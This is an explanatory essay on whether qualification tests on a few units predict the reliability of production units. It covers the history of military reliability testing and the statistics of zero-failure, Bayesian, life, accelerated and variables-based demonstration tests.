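# Does qualification testing predict the reliability of production units?

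## What a qualification test is, and how the practice began

A qualification test uses a few units of a product to show, before full production or release, that a design or process meets its requirements. Manufacturers of aircraft, cars, medical devices and electronics run such tests, and large buyers often require them in contracts. The most important property is usually reliability, the probability that a unit does its job under stated conditions for a stated time.

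Suppose a company designs a power supply for network equipment. It builds three, heats and chills them, shakes them, runs them for several weeks, and sees no failures. Over the next four years it ships a million production units, which are the units that reach users. Hardly any of these go through the same tests, because testing takes weeks and uses up part of a unit's life, so buyers rely on the results from the first three.

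How reasonable that is depends on what one takes the pass to mean. It may mean that the design is sound, so that a power supply built to the drawings will work. It may mean that a particular lot, a group of units made together from the same materials and process settings, is good. Or it may mean that all later production will be good, including units built in year three with another supplier's capacitors. Three passes are decent evidence about the design, because every unit shares it. They are evidence about a lot only if the three units came from that lot. They are evidence about year three only if one also assumes that the factory keeps making the same thing, which the test does not check.

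Developers of AI models make a similar inference when they evaluate a model before release and then run many copies and revised versions of it. Qualification testing developed in telephony and military electronics, where engineers had to work out, mostly by watching equipment fail, which of these claims a test could support.

### From prototype to service

In design verification, the power supply's engineers first check prototypes, often hand-built, against the requirements for output voltage, temperature range and shock resistance. These prototypes never reach a customer, and they may differ from what the factory later makes. In process validation, the factory makes a pilot batch with its real tooling and materials, and the engineers test units from it to find out whether the line can reproduce the design. A qualification test can belong to either stage. Military buyers often ask for it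 on the "first article", an early unit that represents the units to be delivered under the contract.

During full production, the manufacturer runs a lot acceptance test on a sample from each lot, then uses the result to judge the untested units and decide whether to ship the lot. Screening tests every unit and removes weak ones from the population that ships. For example, the factory might run each power supply hot for a day or two, a procedure called burn-in, and discard any that fail.

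The units then go into service, where every one of them runs in conditions that no engineer chose. The manufacturer learns of a failure only if somebody reports it.

### Faults in the design, faults in the making

A design fault is present in every unit, whereas a manufacturing defect is introduced during production and affects only some units. *Reliability Factors for Ground Electronic Equipment* (Henney, Lopatin and Zimmer, 1956), a handbook for the US Air Force, gives an example of each. In one three-phase power supply, the switching tubes cut off so fast that the reverse voltage on the rectifiers rose far more quickly than the rectifier manufacturer recommended. Rectifiers wore out continually until engineers added a network that slowed the rise. More careful assembly would not have prevented this. In the other example, an assembler ruins a half-watt resistor by holding a 500-watt soldering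 iron near it for too long. Some resistors do not return to their original value after such heating, so the unit has a bad part before anyone switches it on, though other units of the same design may not.

Every unit has the rectifier problem, so testing a few is enough to expose it, provided that the test includes the condition that triggers it. Testing a few units is almost useless for finding the resistor defect. If one unit in 500 has the defect, a sample of three will include a bad one only about once in 170 tries. Burn-in is applied to every unit, so it can catch the overheated resistor, but it cannot separate good units from bad when all of them share the fault.

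Between 1951 and 1953 Bell Telephone Laboratories examined 1,763 parts, mainly resistors and capacitors but no tubes, that Navy crews had removed from working equipment. According to Henney and colleagues, the laboratory could not determine the cause in 15 percent of cases. The rest divided about equally among operating conditions, manufacturing defects and design deficiencies, at about 28 percent each. These are shares of failures, not failure rates, because the study covered only parts that had been removed. *Lessons from NASA*, by contrast, attributes more component failures to design errors than to any other cause, and says NASA uses burn-in to weed out badly made units among the components it buys off the shelf. The failures that Bell attributed to operating conditions don't fit neatly under either design or manufacturing. A part that fails this way may have matched its drawings exactly,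 and a factory test will miss the problem unless the test conditions resemble those in service.

The risk of failure can change as a device ages. Henney and colleagues wrote that the most dangerous period for vacuum tubes, the amplifying and switching devices used in electronics before the transistor, was the first 50 or 100 hours, and compared it to childhood mortality. Burn-in is meant to make these early failures happen in the factory. After that period, roughly the same percentage of the surviving tubes failed in each equal stretch of time. Engineers describe this phase with the exponential law, under which the probability of surviving to time *t* is e^(−*t*/θ), where θ is the mean life. Under this law, an old device is as likely as a new one to survive the next hour. Eventually wear-out sets in, because a tube's cathode holds a limited store of electron-emitting material and every hour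 of operation uses some of it.

The same handbook gives the usual estimate of mean life as θ = *Mt*/*f*, for *M* units running *t* hours each with *f* failures in all. For equipment that is repaired and put back to work, this is the mean time between failures, or MTBF. Ten units running 100 hours each with two failures in all give an estimate of 500 hours, and so do two units running 500 hours each with two failures. Under the exponential law the two experiments are equally informative, so testing many units at once can give a quick answer. But if the units wear out at 400 hours, only the longer experiment could reveal it, and a high MTBF from the shorter one would not predict reliability in the second year of service.

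### Sampling inspection and the tube problem

Western Electric, the manufacturing arm of the Bell telephone system, made so many relays and other small parts that inspecting every one was expensive. For some properties it was also pointless, since finding out when a fuse blows destroys the fuse. In the 1920s engineers there and at Bell Telephone Laboratories put sampling on a statistical basis. Under the method of Harold Dodge and Harry Romig, an inspector draws a set number of items at random from a lot, counts the defective ones, and passes the lot if the count stays within a limit. Otherwise, inspectors check the whole lot. Walter Shewhart's control chart plots measurements from successive samples, so that workers can see a drift in the process while the line is still running. Both methods require new samples as production continues, and neither treats a sample from January as evidence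 that a lot made in March is good.

Sampling of this kind mostly showed whether an item was within tolerance on the day of inspection. Vacuum tubes forced engineers to consider how long an item would stay within tolerance. *Highlights from the early (and pre-) history of reliability engineering* (2006) treats statistics and mass production as the enablers of reliability engineering and the unreliable tube as its catalyst.

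The wartime and post-war figures are startling, even allowing for loose data collection. Henney and colleagues cite a report that about 70 percent of the Navy's electronic equipment was not operating properly in 1949. During the war, up to 60 percent of airborne equipment shipped to the Far East arrived damaged, and as much as half of the equipment and spares in storage went bad before use. The Air Force could barely get 20 trouble-free hours out of the electronics on its bombers. The Navy kept nine tubes in the supply line for every one in operation. The *Reliability Engineering Handbook, Volume 1* puts the share of failing tubes in radio communications equipment at 60 to 75 percent.

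Part of the explanation was the growing number of parts. A destroyer carried 60 tubes in 1937 and 3,200 in 1952. Robert Lusser, a German engineer who had worked on the testing of the V-1 flying bomb and later joined the US Army's research division at Redstone Arsenal, calculated how the number of parts affects reliability. If a device needs all of its parts, and the parts fail independently, its reliability is the product of theirs. A device with 100 parts, each 99 percent reliable, works less than 37 percent of the time. For a device with 400 parts to be 80 percent reliable, no more than about one in 1,800 of each type of part may fail. A qualification test on a few tubes cannot distinguish a failure rate of one in 1,800 from one in 100, so a device could be very unreliable even if all its parts had passed their tests.

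The armed services then collected and examined failed tubes on a new scale. Under a Navy contract of April 1951, Aeronautical Radio Inc. (ARINC) gathered tubes that crews had pulled from equipment at eight military bases. Between September 1951 and March 1953 it collected 45,013 tubes from 489,049 sockets, about one for every eleven. Many went to Cornell University, which also received tubes that equipment manufacturers had rejected on their assembly lines. By August 1954 Cornell had tested around 100,000 tubes of 461 types. It examined them visually, then ran electrical tests based on the military specifications, and used microscopy, X-rays and chemical analysis where needed.

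About 30 percent of the tubes tested had no defect according to those specifications, even though they had been removed from equipment as bad.

There are at least two possible explanations for this. Some of the tubes were surely fine and had been removed because a technician repairing a radar replaced several to cure one fault. Others may have met the specification but failed to work in a particular circuit because its designer had not allowed for the full range of tubes that the specification permits. Henney and colleagues drew on both explanations when they concluded that equipment design and maintenance had to change so that crews used a tube over its whole permitted range before discarding it. They also warned against drawing broad conclusions about tube reliability from the programme, since the tubes came from many manufacturers and many applications. Still, the 30 percent figure is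 an early measurement of the gap between meeting a specification on the bench and working satisfactorily in service, which a stricter test on the tube alone would not necessarily close.

In a parallel study of other components, the Vitro Corporation analysed nearly 30,000 Navy failure reports from 1949 and 1950. Its data were weaker, because repairmen had filed the reports voluntarily and they covered perhaps 2 or 3 percent of the failures in the period. Even so, Vitro found that some parts failed because designers had run them close to their maximum power or voltage. It also found that the nine most commonly used types of part were somewhat more reliable than less common types.

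### Testing before full production

A joint Army-Navy committee on vacuum tubes had existed since June 1943, and Bennett (1960) traces the official groups on tubes and reliability that followed it. The Ad Hoc Group on Reliability of Electronic Equipment, which began work in December 1950, mattered most for testing. Its findings appeared as the Defense Department's *Progress report of AD HOC group on reliability of electronic equipment* (1952). Henney and colleagues list the group's six recommendations, two of which together amount to the modern qualification test. The group said the services should set numerical reliability requirements and should evaluate newly designed equipment thoroughly, in the laboratory and in the field, before authorizing full-scale production. The evaluation depends on the requirements, because equipment can fail it only if there is a number to meet.

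Carhart (1952), in *Reliability in Guided Missile Systems*, a RAND Corporation paper, gave a reason, which still holds, for testing in both the laboratory and the field. Engineers had little good data on the shock, vibration, temperature and humidity that a missile meets between factory and target. If they guessed wrong when they set up a simulation, designers might build missiles to survive the simulation rather than real conditions. *The Experimental Determination of Guided Missile Reliability*, from 1954, went further and argued that the mixture of stresses on a missile is too complex for any laboratory procedure to determine its reliability, whereas a programme of test flights comes close to the conditions of use. But test flights are expensive and leave little to examine. When American teams fired 68 captured V-2 rockets after the war, 36 failed, and the cause was established for only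 six of those failures.

The V-2 has one of the earliest reliability records to follow a complex product from development through mass use. Carhart reports that two of the first 18 rockets worked. The Germans fired some 3,000 in development, testing and training, and made about 62,000 changes during production. Reliability reached 75 or 80 percent in the campaign against London and Antwerp, and was 47 percent in the American firings, with German technicians helping. The same type of rocket was handled differently in the two cases, so neither percentage was a property of the V-2 alone. With so many changes, a test of an early rocket would also have been a test of a version that the factory soon stopped making. Carhart advised that once a missile had shown enough reliability for the services to accept it, somebody had to keep monitoring failures, as quality control does in a factory, to make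 sure that reliability stayed within acceptable limits.

Military users keenly felt the lack of such evidence. In *What Reliability Means to SAC* (1960), Lieutenant Colonel Anderson of the US Strategic Air Command told a symposium that planners could depend on a design goal only after it had been demonstrated. They had hundreds of thousands of bomber sorties to go by, but no comparable record for missiles.

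The recommendation to test before full production never became a strict rule. Cherry, Easterling and colleagues (2015), in *Summary of the National Research Council Report on "Reliability Growth"*, looked at the 52 major US defence systems on which the Pentagon's test office reported to Congress between 2006 and 2011. Half missed their reliability thresholds, but all 52 went into full-rate production. The urgency of getting new capabilities into the field often outweighed reliability concerns. The fact that a product is in production is therefore only weak evidence that it passed such a test.

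### Passing, and passing with room to spare

A result of "pass" or "fail" doesn't show how far the typical unit is from the limit or how much units differ from one another. These are the important quantities under Carhart's definition of reliability, which is based on the distribution of measurements from many units. For example, the reliability of a rocket motor is the fraction of motors whose thrust stays within limits for the required time. Looser quality control and harsher environments both widen the spread of thrust.

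Suppose a bracket must hold a load of 100. One design breaks at 150 on average and another at 110, both with a standard deviation of 10. If breaking loads follow the normal distribution, fewer than one in a million of the stronger brackets will break below 100, compared with about 16 percent of the weaker ones. Yet if an engineer loads three of the weaker brackets to 100, all three will hold about six times in ten. When they do, an engineer who stops at 100 sees the same result for both designs. An engineer who instead increases the load until the brackets break will see the difference after breaking only a few of each.

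Lusser became known at Redstone for pressing this second approach, testing to failure and measuring the scatter. The U.S. Army's *Reliability Handbook* also argues in its preface that tests to failure are needed to manage the safety margins designers add for high reliability, because only these tests give unbiased estimates. Convair did something similar with parts of the Atlas missile. *Safety Margins Established by Combined Environmental Tests Increase Atlas Missile Component Reliability* (Campbell, 1961) describes a programme called "Search for Critical Weaknesses", which tested selected components under several environmental stresses at once, at and beyond the design requirement, so that engineers could correct weaknesses before they caused failures in operation.

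Testing to failure yields more information from each unit but destroys it. It also gives some protection against later changes in production, since a design with a wide margin can tolerate a modest loss of quality. But the spread in the results is measured only on the units tested. If the factory changes a supplier and the spread doubles, the old measurement is out of date, and only testing new samples will reveal the change.

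### AGREE and MIL-STD-781

The Ad Hoc Group had also asked for a permanent successor, and in August 1952 the Defense Department created the Advisory Group on Reliability of Electronic Equipment, or AGREE. *Highlights from the early (and pre-) history of reliability engineering* describes the group's 1957 report as foundational to the discipline. The group turned the demand for proof into a routine test, in which testers ran equipment through cycles of temperature and vibration, counted hours and failures, and compared the totals with a required MTBF. In its own publicity, RCA (1969) claimed to have been the first company to apply this reliability demonstration testing. In the 1960s the method became a military standard, MIL-STD-781, which buyers could cite in a contract.

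MIL-STD-781 has separate phases for qualification and production, and one Navy specification that invokes it, *MIL-S-85018A(AS)*, gives the numbers. The manufacturer must put at least three units through the qualification phase before the Navy accepts any equipment under the contract. The production phase then covers every unit the factory makes. Each unit runs for 100 hours of burn-in, and the manufacturer adds its hours and failures to a running total kept since the start of the contract. The standard provides two lines on a chart of failures against hours. If the total crosses one line, the result is "accept", and burn-in drops to 50 hours per unit. If it crosses the other, the manufacturer must notify the buyer, who may stop taking deliveries. While the total stays between the lines, the count and the deliveries both continue.

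Every unit first passes an individual test. The manufacturer then picks one unit from the first 51, one from the next 75, one from the next 100 and one from each further 200 or part of 200, and operates them under vibration and at varying temperatures and simulated altitudes. For an order of 1,000, the manufacturer tests seven units this way, or six if it has already run first-article tests. The later handbook *MIL HDBK 781A* offers a wider choice, with methods for tracking reliability growth during development, environmental stress screening, fixed-length tests and tests on all equipment.

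The Navy's engineers used the qualification phase to decide whether deliveries could begin. They judged the reliability of the delivered units by counting failures in those units. Even after three units had passed qualification, they required every later unit to run for 100 hours, and they could halt the contract based on the total number of failures.

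## What a passed test on a sample proves, by calculation

The Navy's supplier had to put three units through qualification before deliveries could begin. We can calculate how much three passes prove if we assume that tested and shipped units all come from one unchanging population, in which every unit has the same chance *R* of passing the test, independently of the others. All the formulas below depend on this generous assumption, which samples from a single lot often violate.

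If each unit passes with probability *R*, then *n* units all pass with probability *R*ⁿ. Suppose half of all power supplies built to some design would fail the test. A sample of three would still all pass one time in eight, so three passes are weak evidence that the design's failure rate is below half.

To get a rule out of this, the buyer picks a confidence level *C* and rules out every value of *R* that would produce *n* straight passes with probability below 1 − *C*. The lowest reliability left standing satisfies

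*R*ⁿ = 1 − *C*

and taking logarithms gives the number of units needed to show a chosen reliability:

*n* = ln(1 − *C*) / ln *R*, rounded up.

For three power supplies and 95 percent confidence, *R* is the cube root of 0.05, or about 0.37. The engineers have shown that at least 37 percent of units would pass the same test.

Testing to higher requirements soon becomes expensive. Falk and Meeker (2023), in *Heart Valve Component Fatigue Demonstration Testing Attribute and Variables Demonstration Test Planning*, give the usual requirement for the structural parts of artificial heart valves as 90 percent reliability at 95 percent confidence, which takes 29 units. Chen (2023), in *Statistical Interpretation of Life Test*, describes a military specification for microcircuits that requires 45 parts to run for 1,000 hours at 125 °C. If none fails, the buyer has 90 percent confidence that fewer than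 5 percent are defective. Benedict (1968), in *Reliability-Confidence Combinations for Small-Sample Tests of Aerospace Ordnance Items*, thought 99.9 percent reliability might be appropriate for single-shot devices, which a test destroys. Showing that at only 70 percent confidence takes about 1,200 samples for each type of destructive test, which he called economically prohibitive in many cases. At 95 percent confidence it would take 2,995.

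When the failure rate *f* = 1 − *R* is small, the required number of units *n* is about 3/*f* at 95 percent confidence and 2.3/*f* at 90 percent. Demonstrating a failure rate ten times lower therefore takes ten times as many units, whereas going from 90 to 99 percent confidence only doubles the number. A supplier that advertises the confidence level first is leading with the figure that takes fewer extra units to improve.

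According to Chen, 90 percent confidence means that if engineers repeated the whole experiment many times and calculated an interval each time, 90 percent of those intervals would contain the true value. The confidence level describes the procedure, so it doesn't give the probability that this design is good, let alone that a given unit will work.

### Five passes and many conclusions

Because the formula contains both *R* and *C*, a single result supports any number of statements, each pairing a reliability with a confidence level. Benedict lists several for five passes in five tests: 99 percent reliability at 5 percent confidence, 90 percent at 41, 87 percent at 50, 80 percent at 67, 60 percent at 92, and 40 percent at 99. All of these are true, so the same five tests can sound reassuring or worrying depending on which statement is quoted.

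Benedict then asked how many of six more items from the same lot should work. "80 percent reliability at 67 percent confidence" doesn't mean that five will (80 percent), or four (67 percent), or three (80 percent of 67 percent). The formula gives how often lots of a given quality would pass, and a forecast also requires some idea of how common good and bad lots were to begin with. The Western Electric engineers who developed the method had such an idea from earlier shipments. In Benedict's illustration, shipments are normally 98 percent reliable, with an occasional bad lot at 80 percent. Aerospace ordnance, however, often came from one short production run with no history.

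So he tried assuming that, before the test, every failure rate from 0 to 100 percent was equally likely. Statisticians call such a starting assumption a prior, and this one a uniform prior. An appendix by his colleague R. G. Chamberlain explains the calculation with a warehouse of 101 million boxes, each holding 100 parts. A million boxes contain no good parts, a million contain one, and so on up to a million with all 100 good. Someone takes one part from every box, tests it, and throws out the box if the part fails. The pile of boxes with 90 good parts loses a tenth of its boxes, while the pile with 10 good parts loses nine-tenths. After *n* rounds, the pile with *p* good parts per box has shrunk to about (*p*/100)ⁿ of its original size. A lot that has passed *n* tests is like a box picked at random from what remains, and the share of remaining boxes with reliability of at least *R* is

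1 − *R*ⁿ⁺¹.

After eight passes, there is a 61 percent chance that the failure rate is below 10 percent, a 25 percent chance that it is between 10 and 20 percent, and about a 13 percent chance that it is higher. The average reliability of the remaining boxes is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), which is nine in ten for *n* = 8. A buyer who plans on one failure in ten therefore runs a considerable risk of getting at least twice that. Benedict pointed out that a radio factory can tolerate this because workers replace bad capacitors when a finished set fails its final test. In an ordnance system, final inspection may not find the bad part.

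After *n* passes, the chance that the next *N* items all work is (*n* + 1)/(*N* + *n* + 1). After five passes, the chance that the six further items all work is therefore 6/12, or one half, and on average a little over five of them will work.

### What the prior contributes

Benedict's formula has *n* + 1 where the classical formula has *n*, so in this calculation assuming a uniform prior has the same effect as one more passed test. Engineers still use Benedict's formula. A 2025 column in the magazine Electronics Cooling reports 25 components that went through 3,600 temperature cycles without growing tin whiskers, small crystals that can cause short circuits. It gives their reliability as 92 percent at 90 percent confidence, where the classical formula gives 91. For groups of 150 components, the figure rose only to 98 percent.

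The assumption adds the equivalent of only one extra pass, but it is odd because it implies that a new design is as likely to be 5 percent reliable as 95 percent. A manufacturer who believed this would expect to pass a 29-unit test only one time in 30, and would be unlikely to pay for the test. Chamberlain called the assumption "usually conservative", which seems fair for products from competent firms.

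The uniform prior makes designs look too reliable when bad designs are common. Suppose nine in ten designs sent for testing have a fault that makes 20 percent of units fail, while in the tenth only 1 percent fail. A bad design has about a 17 percent chance of passing all eight tests, and a good one has a 92 percent chance. Of the designs that get eight passes, 62 percent are still bad. With the uniform prior, the chance of a failure rate above 20 percent after eight passes would be only 13 percent.

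*Assurance for sample size determination in reliability demonstration testing* (Wilson and Farrow, 2019) proposes using two priors. The first describes the producer's own beliefs and is used to choose how many units to test, because the producer bears the loss if the test fails. For judging the result, the paper suggests a sceptical prior, for example one that gives the product only a 5 percent chance of meeting its target before testing. The producer can then use past test data to plan the test without that data automatically counting in the product's favour, and the producer's optimism doesn't affect how the result is judged. Somebody still has to choose how sceptical the second prior should be, and with only a handful of tests that choice can decide the outcome.

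Small lots pose a further problem when testing destroys the sample. ISO 2859-2 aims to hold the chance of accepting a lot at the limiting quality to about 10 percent, but it counts the sampled items as part of the lot. *Plans for acceptance sampling by attributes when observations are destructive* (Bernburg and Klauenberg, 2025) gives the example of a lot of 90 from which an inspector tests 50 items and finds none bad. If the limit is 2 percent, even one bad item among the remaining 40 exceeds it. With a uniform prior, the probability of at least one bad item among those 40 is 44 percent. Benedict's formula gives the same answer, since the chance that all 40 are good is 51/91.

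*Computation of Reliability Statistics for Finite Samples of Success-Failure Experiments* (Joshi, 2023) gives a higher reliability for small builds because it counts the units that passed the test. After ten passes, at about 89 percent confidence, the reliability is 90 percent if only ten more units will follow, against 80 percent for unlimited production. The 90 percent applies to all twenty units, which is reasonable if the customer receives the ten that were tested. If the test used them up, the guarantee for the ten new units is still 80 percent.

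### Why a good product can fail

The operating characteristic curve plots the probability of passing a given test against the product's true reliability. It shows both the buyer's risk that a bad product will pass, which the calculations so far have addressed, and the producer's risk that a good product will fail the test. An ideal curve would stay at zero up to the required reliability and then jump to one. Real curves rise more gradually, especially when the sample is small.

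Falk and Meeker calculated that a part with 99 percent reliability passes the 29-unit test only 74.7 percent of the time. So one time in four, a part that fails a tenth as often as the requirement allows would be turned down. If the plan permits one failure, it needs 46 units to protect the patient equally well, but the same part now passes 92.2 percent of the time. With two failures permitted it needs 61 units. Their formula gives these chances of passing:

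| True reliability | 29 units, no failures | 46 units, at most one | 61 units, at most two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 95% | 23% | 32% | 41% |
| 99% | 75% | 92% | 98% |
| 99.9% | 97% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The consumer's risk is the chance that an unacceptable product passes, and the producer's risk is the chance that an acceptable one fails. All three plans have a consumer's risk of about 5 percent at 90 percent reliability. The extra units in the second and third plans mainly benefit the producer, which is why Falk and Meeker leave the producer's risk to the firm's discretion but treat the consumer's risk as a matter of patient safety.

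The table also shows that a part must be about 99.6 percent reliable to have a 90 percent chance of passing the 29-unit test. Manufacturers who know their product and want to avoid failing will therefore tend to submit parts well above the 90 percent reliability that a pass demonstrates, which weakens the complaint that a zero-failure test proves very little. But this is an inference about manufacturers, and a buyer who can't see their development data has to take it partly on trust.

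Wilson and Farrow distinguish three meanings of "consumer's risk". The classical risk is the chance that a product passes when its reliability is one chosen unacceptable value. The average risk is the chance that a product passes when its reliability is anywhere below a threshold. The posterior risk is the chance that a product that has passed is below the threshold. For the 29-unit test, with a 90 percent threshold and a uniform prior, these are 4.7 percent, 0.16 percent and 4.2 percent. The average risk is low because, under a uniform prior, most products below the threshold are so unreliable that they almost never pass. A supplier could correctly quote 0.16 percent as the consumer's risk, but most buyers care about the posterior risk, which depends on the prior.

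Retesting undermines all of these numbers. A firm whose part is 90 percent reliable has a less than 5 percent chance of passing the 29-unit test in one try, but about a 13 percent chance of passing at least once in three tries with fresh units each time. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) applies the method to AI systems that developers may have tuned to pass. It notes that locking a system's settings before the test would also require rules for what happens after a failed test.

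### Counting hours instead of units

A power supply has to keep working, so a bare pass or fail at the end of a test leaves out much of what its buyer wants to know. If failures follow the exponential law, with a constant failure rate λ, then *n* units all run for *T* hours without failure with probability e^(−λ*nT*). Setting this equal to 1 − *C* gives an upper limit on the failure rate:

λ = −ln(1 − *C*) / (*nT*).

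As in the MTBF estimate, only the total running time matters. In Chen's example, 45 parts running for 1,000 hours each accumulate 45,000 device-hours. If none fails, the mean life is at least 19,500 hours at 90 percent confidence, which is over two years, from a test that lasts six weeks. The semiconductor industry's standard specifies 77 parts from each of three lots, or 231,000 device-hours, which raises the limit to about 100,000 hours, over eleven years. Extrapolating from weeks to years depends entirely on the exponential law. Without it, the 45 parts show only that at least 95 percent will last for 1,000 hours at the test temperature. The industry standard also states that its test duration does not necessarily demonstrate the lifetime a particular use requires.

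For repairable equipment, the usual test runs for a fixed time and allows a fixed number of failures. *The Robust Classical MTBF Test* (Roltsch, 2024) tabulates plans that hold both the producer's risk of failing good equipment and the buyer's risk of accepting bad equipment to about 20 percent. The test length depends on the discrimination ratio, which is the MTBF the producer aims for divided by the lowest MTBF the buyer will accept. With a minimum of 500 hours and an aim of 1,000, the ratio is 2, and the test lasts 7.9 times the minimum, or about 3,950 hours, with up to five failures allowed. If the producer aims for only 750 hours, the test takes 9,600 hours and allows 15 failures, because the two MTBFs are closer together and harder to tell apart. A zero-failure test would protect the buyer equally well in only about 805 hours, but equipment with twice the required MTBF would fail it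 more often than not. The Department of Defense's *Handbook for Reliability Test Methods, Plans, and Environments* offers families of plans at 10, 20 and 30 percent consumer's risk, so a programme can choose its level of protection.

A life test that assumes a constant failure rate can pass a bad product if the failure rate isn't constant. *On the Performance of Weibull Life Tests Based on Exponential Life Testing* (Samaniego and Chong, 1999) reviews an example that Zelen and Dannemiller published in 1961. Their test was meant to tell a mean life of 1,000 hours from one of 500, with a 10 percent risk of rejecting the better product and a 10 percent risk of accepting the worse one. The tester starts 28 units and stops at the 14th failure. When the units wear out with age, so that most lifetimes cluster around the mean, the test has a 98.5 percent chance of accepting a product with a mean life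 of only 500 hours.

When the 14th unit fails, the 14 still running have each run for nearly 500 hours, and the tester counts those hours too. Total hours divided by 14 failures comes to about 850, above the pass mark of just under 700, so the bad product passes. The remaining units are about to fail, but under the exponential law they count as good as new. Even with a milder form of wear-out, the test accepts the bad product 46 percent of the time.

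Running every unit until it fails removes most of the problem. The risks at 500 and 1,000 hours then both fall below their planned values, because two means are easier to tell apart when lifetimes cluster around them. The test is still lenient toward products between those two values. A product with a mean life of 750 hours is accepted as a 1,000-hour product 84 percent of the time, compared with 62 percent under the exponential law. Testing every unit to failure also takes much longer, which stopping early was meant to avoid.

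Roltsch defends the assumption of a constant failure rate for a different case, in which one new repairable system is tested for several times its required MTBF. A Defense Department guide calls demonstrations under the military handbook controversial because they make this assumption, a criticism he thinks is mistaken. He considers systems whose MTBF declines with age so much that its average over their whole life only just meets the requirement. For what he regards as a typical system, the consumer's risk rises from the planned 20 percent to at most 31 percent, and for a nearly worst case to 44 percent. Burn-in for a period equal to the required MTBF reduces these only to 29 and 42 percent. He calls the test robust because the risk rises only within a narrow range of rates of decline. If the MTBF declines more slowly, the lifetime average is still acceptable, and if it declines faster,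 the system usually fails the test.

Roltsch's argument answers only part of the earlier criticism. Zelen and Dannemiller dealt with items that fail once, with many tested together for a short time. Roltsch says that pooling several systems shortens the test and increases the risk from declining MTBF. His ceiling also depends on his judgement that a system that starts out much better than its target and then decays steeply is unlikely to get through development. The assumption of a constant failure rate looks defensible for a long test of a radar with hundreds of replaceable parts, but not for a test of a thousand identical bearings, each run for a small part of its life.

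### Trading units for time

The Weibull distribution allows the failure rate to change with age while keeping the formulas simple. The chance of surviving to time *t* is e^(−(*t*/η)^β), where η sets the time scale and β sets the shape. When β is below 1, the failure rate falls with age, as it did for new vacuum tubes. When β is 1, the rate is constant and the distribution is exponential. When β is above 1, the rate rises with age, as in wear-out.

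Samaniego and Chong note that a Weibull lifetime raised to the power β follows the exponential law. Running one unit without failure for *k* times the required life therefore counts as much as running *k*^β units for the required life once, and the zero-failure rule becomes

*n* = ln(1 − *C*) / (*k*^β ln *R*).

Testing for two lifetimes instead of one reduces the number of units required from 29 to 15 if β is 1, to 8 if β is 2, and to 4 if β is 3. Testing longer to use fewer units is very attractive to a firm whose prototypes are expensive.

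The saving depends on β, and a test in which nothing fails gives almost no information about β. Suppose engineers assume β is 3, run four units for two lifetimes each with no failures, and claim 95 percent confidence in 90 percent reliability. If β is really 1, their confidence is only 57 percent. Assuming too low a β also overstates confidence when the test is shorter than one lifetime. If the engineers assume β is 1 and run 57 units for half a lifetime each with no failures, they would again claim 95 percent confidence. If β is really 3, their confidence is only 53 percent, because units that wear out hardly ever fail in the first half of their life.

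The safe choice is therefore a low β when testing fewer units for longer, and a high β when testing more units for less time. The guide E3291 from the standards body ASTM lists β, the Weibull shape, among its symbols, alongside sample size, confidence and the number of failures allowed. Engineers can also estimate β from units that failed in earlier tests. Electronics Cooling describes the resulting conflict in a typical firm, where designers hope that nothing fails in qualification and analysts need failures to estimate anything. Satisfying both means testing well past qualification, which the people paying for the test rarely want.

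### Tests under extra stress

If even one lifetime is too long to wait, engineers can raise the stress. For semiconductors they commonly use heat, together with the Arrhenius formula, in which failure speeds up by the factor

exp[(*E*/*k*)(1/*T*₁ − 1/*T*₂)],

where *T*₁ and *T*₂ are the temperatures in use and in the test, in kelvins, *k* is Boltzmann's constant, and *E* is the activation energy, a measure of how strongly heat speeds up the process that causes failure. Chen assumes 0.3 electronvolts. A test at 125 °C then ages parts 6.46 times as fast as use at 55 °C.

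With that factor and a constant failure rate, she calculates how many parts must run for 1,000 hours without failure to demonstrate ten years of life at 55 °C. At 90 percent confidence, the 45 parts in the military life test show only that half of all parts will last that long. Showing it for 90 percent of parts requires testing 501, and showing it for 99 percent requires testing 7,178.

The result is very sensitive to the activation energy. At 0.7 electronvolts instead of 0.3, the factor would be about 78, and the same 1,000 hours of testing would represent nearly nine years of use instead of nine months. An engineer who assumes too high a value can overstate the demonstrated life tenfold. Engineers can guard against this by assuming a low value, as Chen does, or by testing at several temperatures and estimating the effect of temperature from the failures.

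Neither helps if the extra stress makes parts fail in a way they never would in use, or if the failure that matters in use hardly responds to the stress. To guard against the first problem, Falk and Meeker recommend testing heart valve parts at four or more levels of strain, with the highest kept low enough that parts break in the same way as at lower levels. Engineers should compare where the parts break with where a computer model predicts they will. Even a manufacturer running a plain zero-failure test should break a few extra parts under higher strain, to confirm that the test loads them as a beating heart would.

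Recent statistical work focuses on making such tests efficient. For example, *Optimal Accelerated Life Testing Sampling Plan Design with Piecewise Linear Function based* (2026) presents a method for designing accelerated tests that keep both the producer's and the consumer's risk within limits. The method uses a normal approximation that becomes accurate as samples grow, so the stated risks are only approximate for a handful of units.

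### Measuring instead of counting

The pass-or-fail tests above are called tests by attributes. A test by variables instead records a measured value, such as the load at which each bracket breaks. If engineers know the shape of the distribution, they can estimate its mean and spread from a few units and calculate how many others would fall below the limit. Benedict thought about six samples could then be enough to qualify an item for 99.9 percent reliability, compared with 1,200 when counting passes.

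If breaking loads follow the normal distribution, the mean must be 3.1 standard deviations above the limit for 99.9 percent of brackets to hold. Six measurements give only rough estimates of the mean and standard deviation, so for 70 percent confidence the sample mean should be roughly four sample standard deviations above the limit. The engineer can demonstrate 99.9 percent reliability this way even if none of the six brackets breaks near the limit.

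The calculation is least reliable in the tail of the distribution. Benedict warned that six results may agree perfectly well with some assumed distribution and that using it to predict extreme cases "may be grossly misleading". The logistic distribution looks much like the normal, and no one could distinguish the two with six measurements. With the same mean and standard deviation, though, the logistic puts nearly four times as many brackets beyond the 3.1 mark. Manufacturing defects can cause an even larger error. If one bracket in 100 has a crack that halves its strength, a sample of six will contain no cracked bracket 94 percent of the time. The measurements will then look excellent, even though the true failure rate is at least ten times the target.

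One reason to measure anyway is that nothing else is affordable. If six units all pass, the zero-failure rule supports a claim of about 82 percent reliability at 70 percent confidence, which is useless for a component a spacecraft depends on. Measuring is also easier to justify when there is a physical reason to expect a certain distribution, or a large body of data from similar parts.

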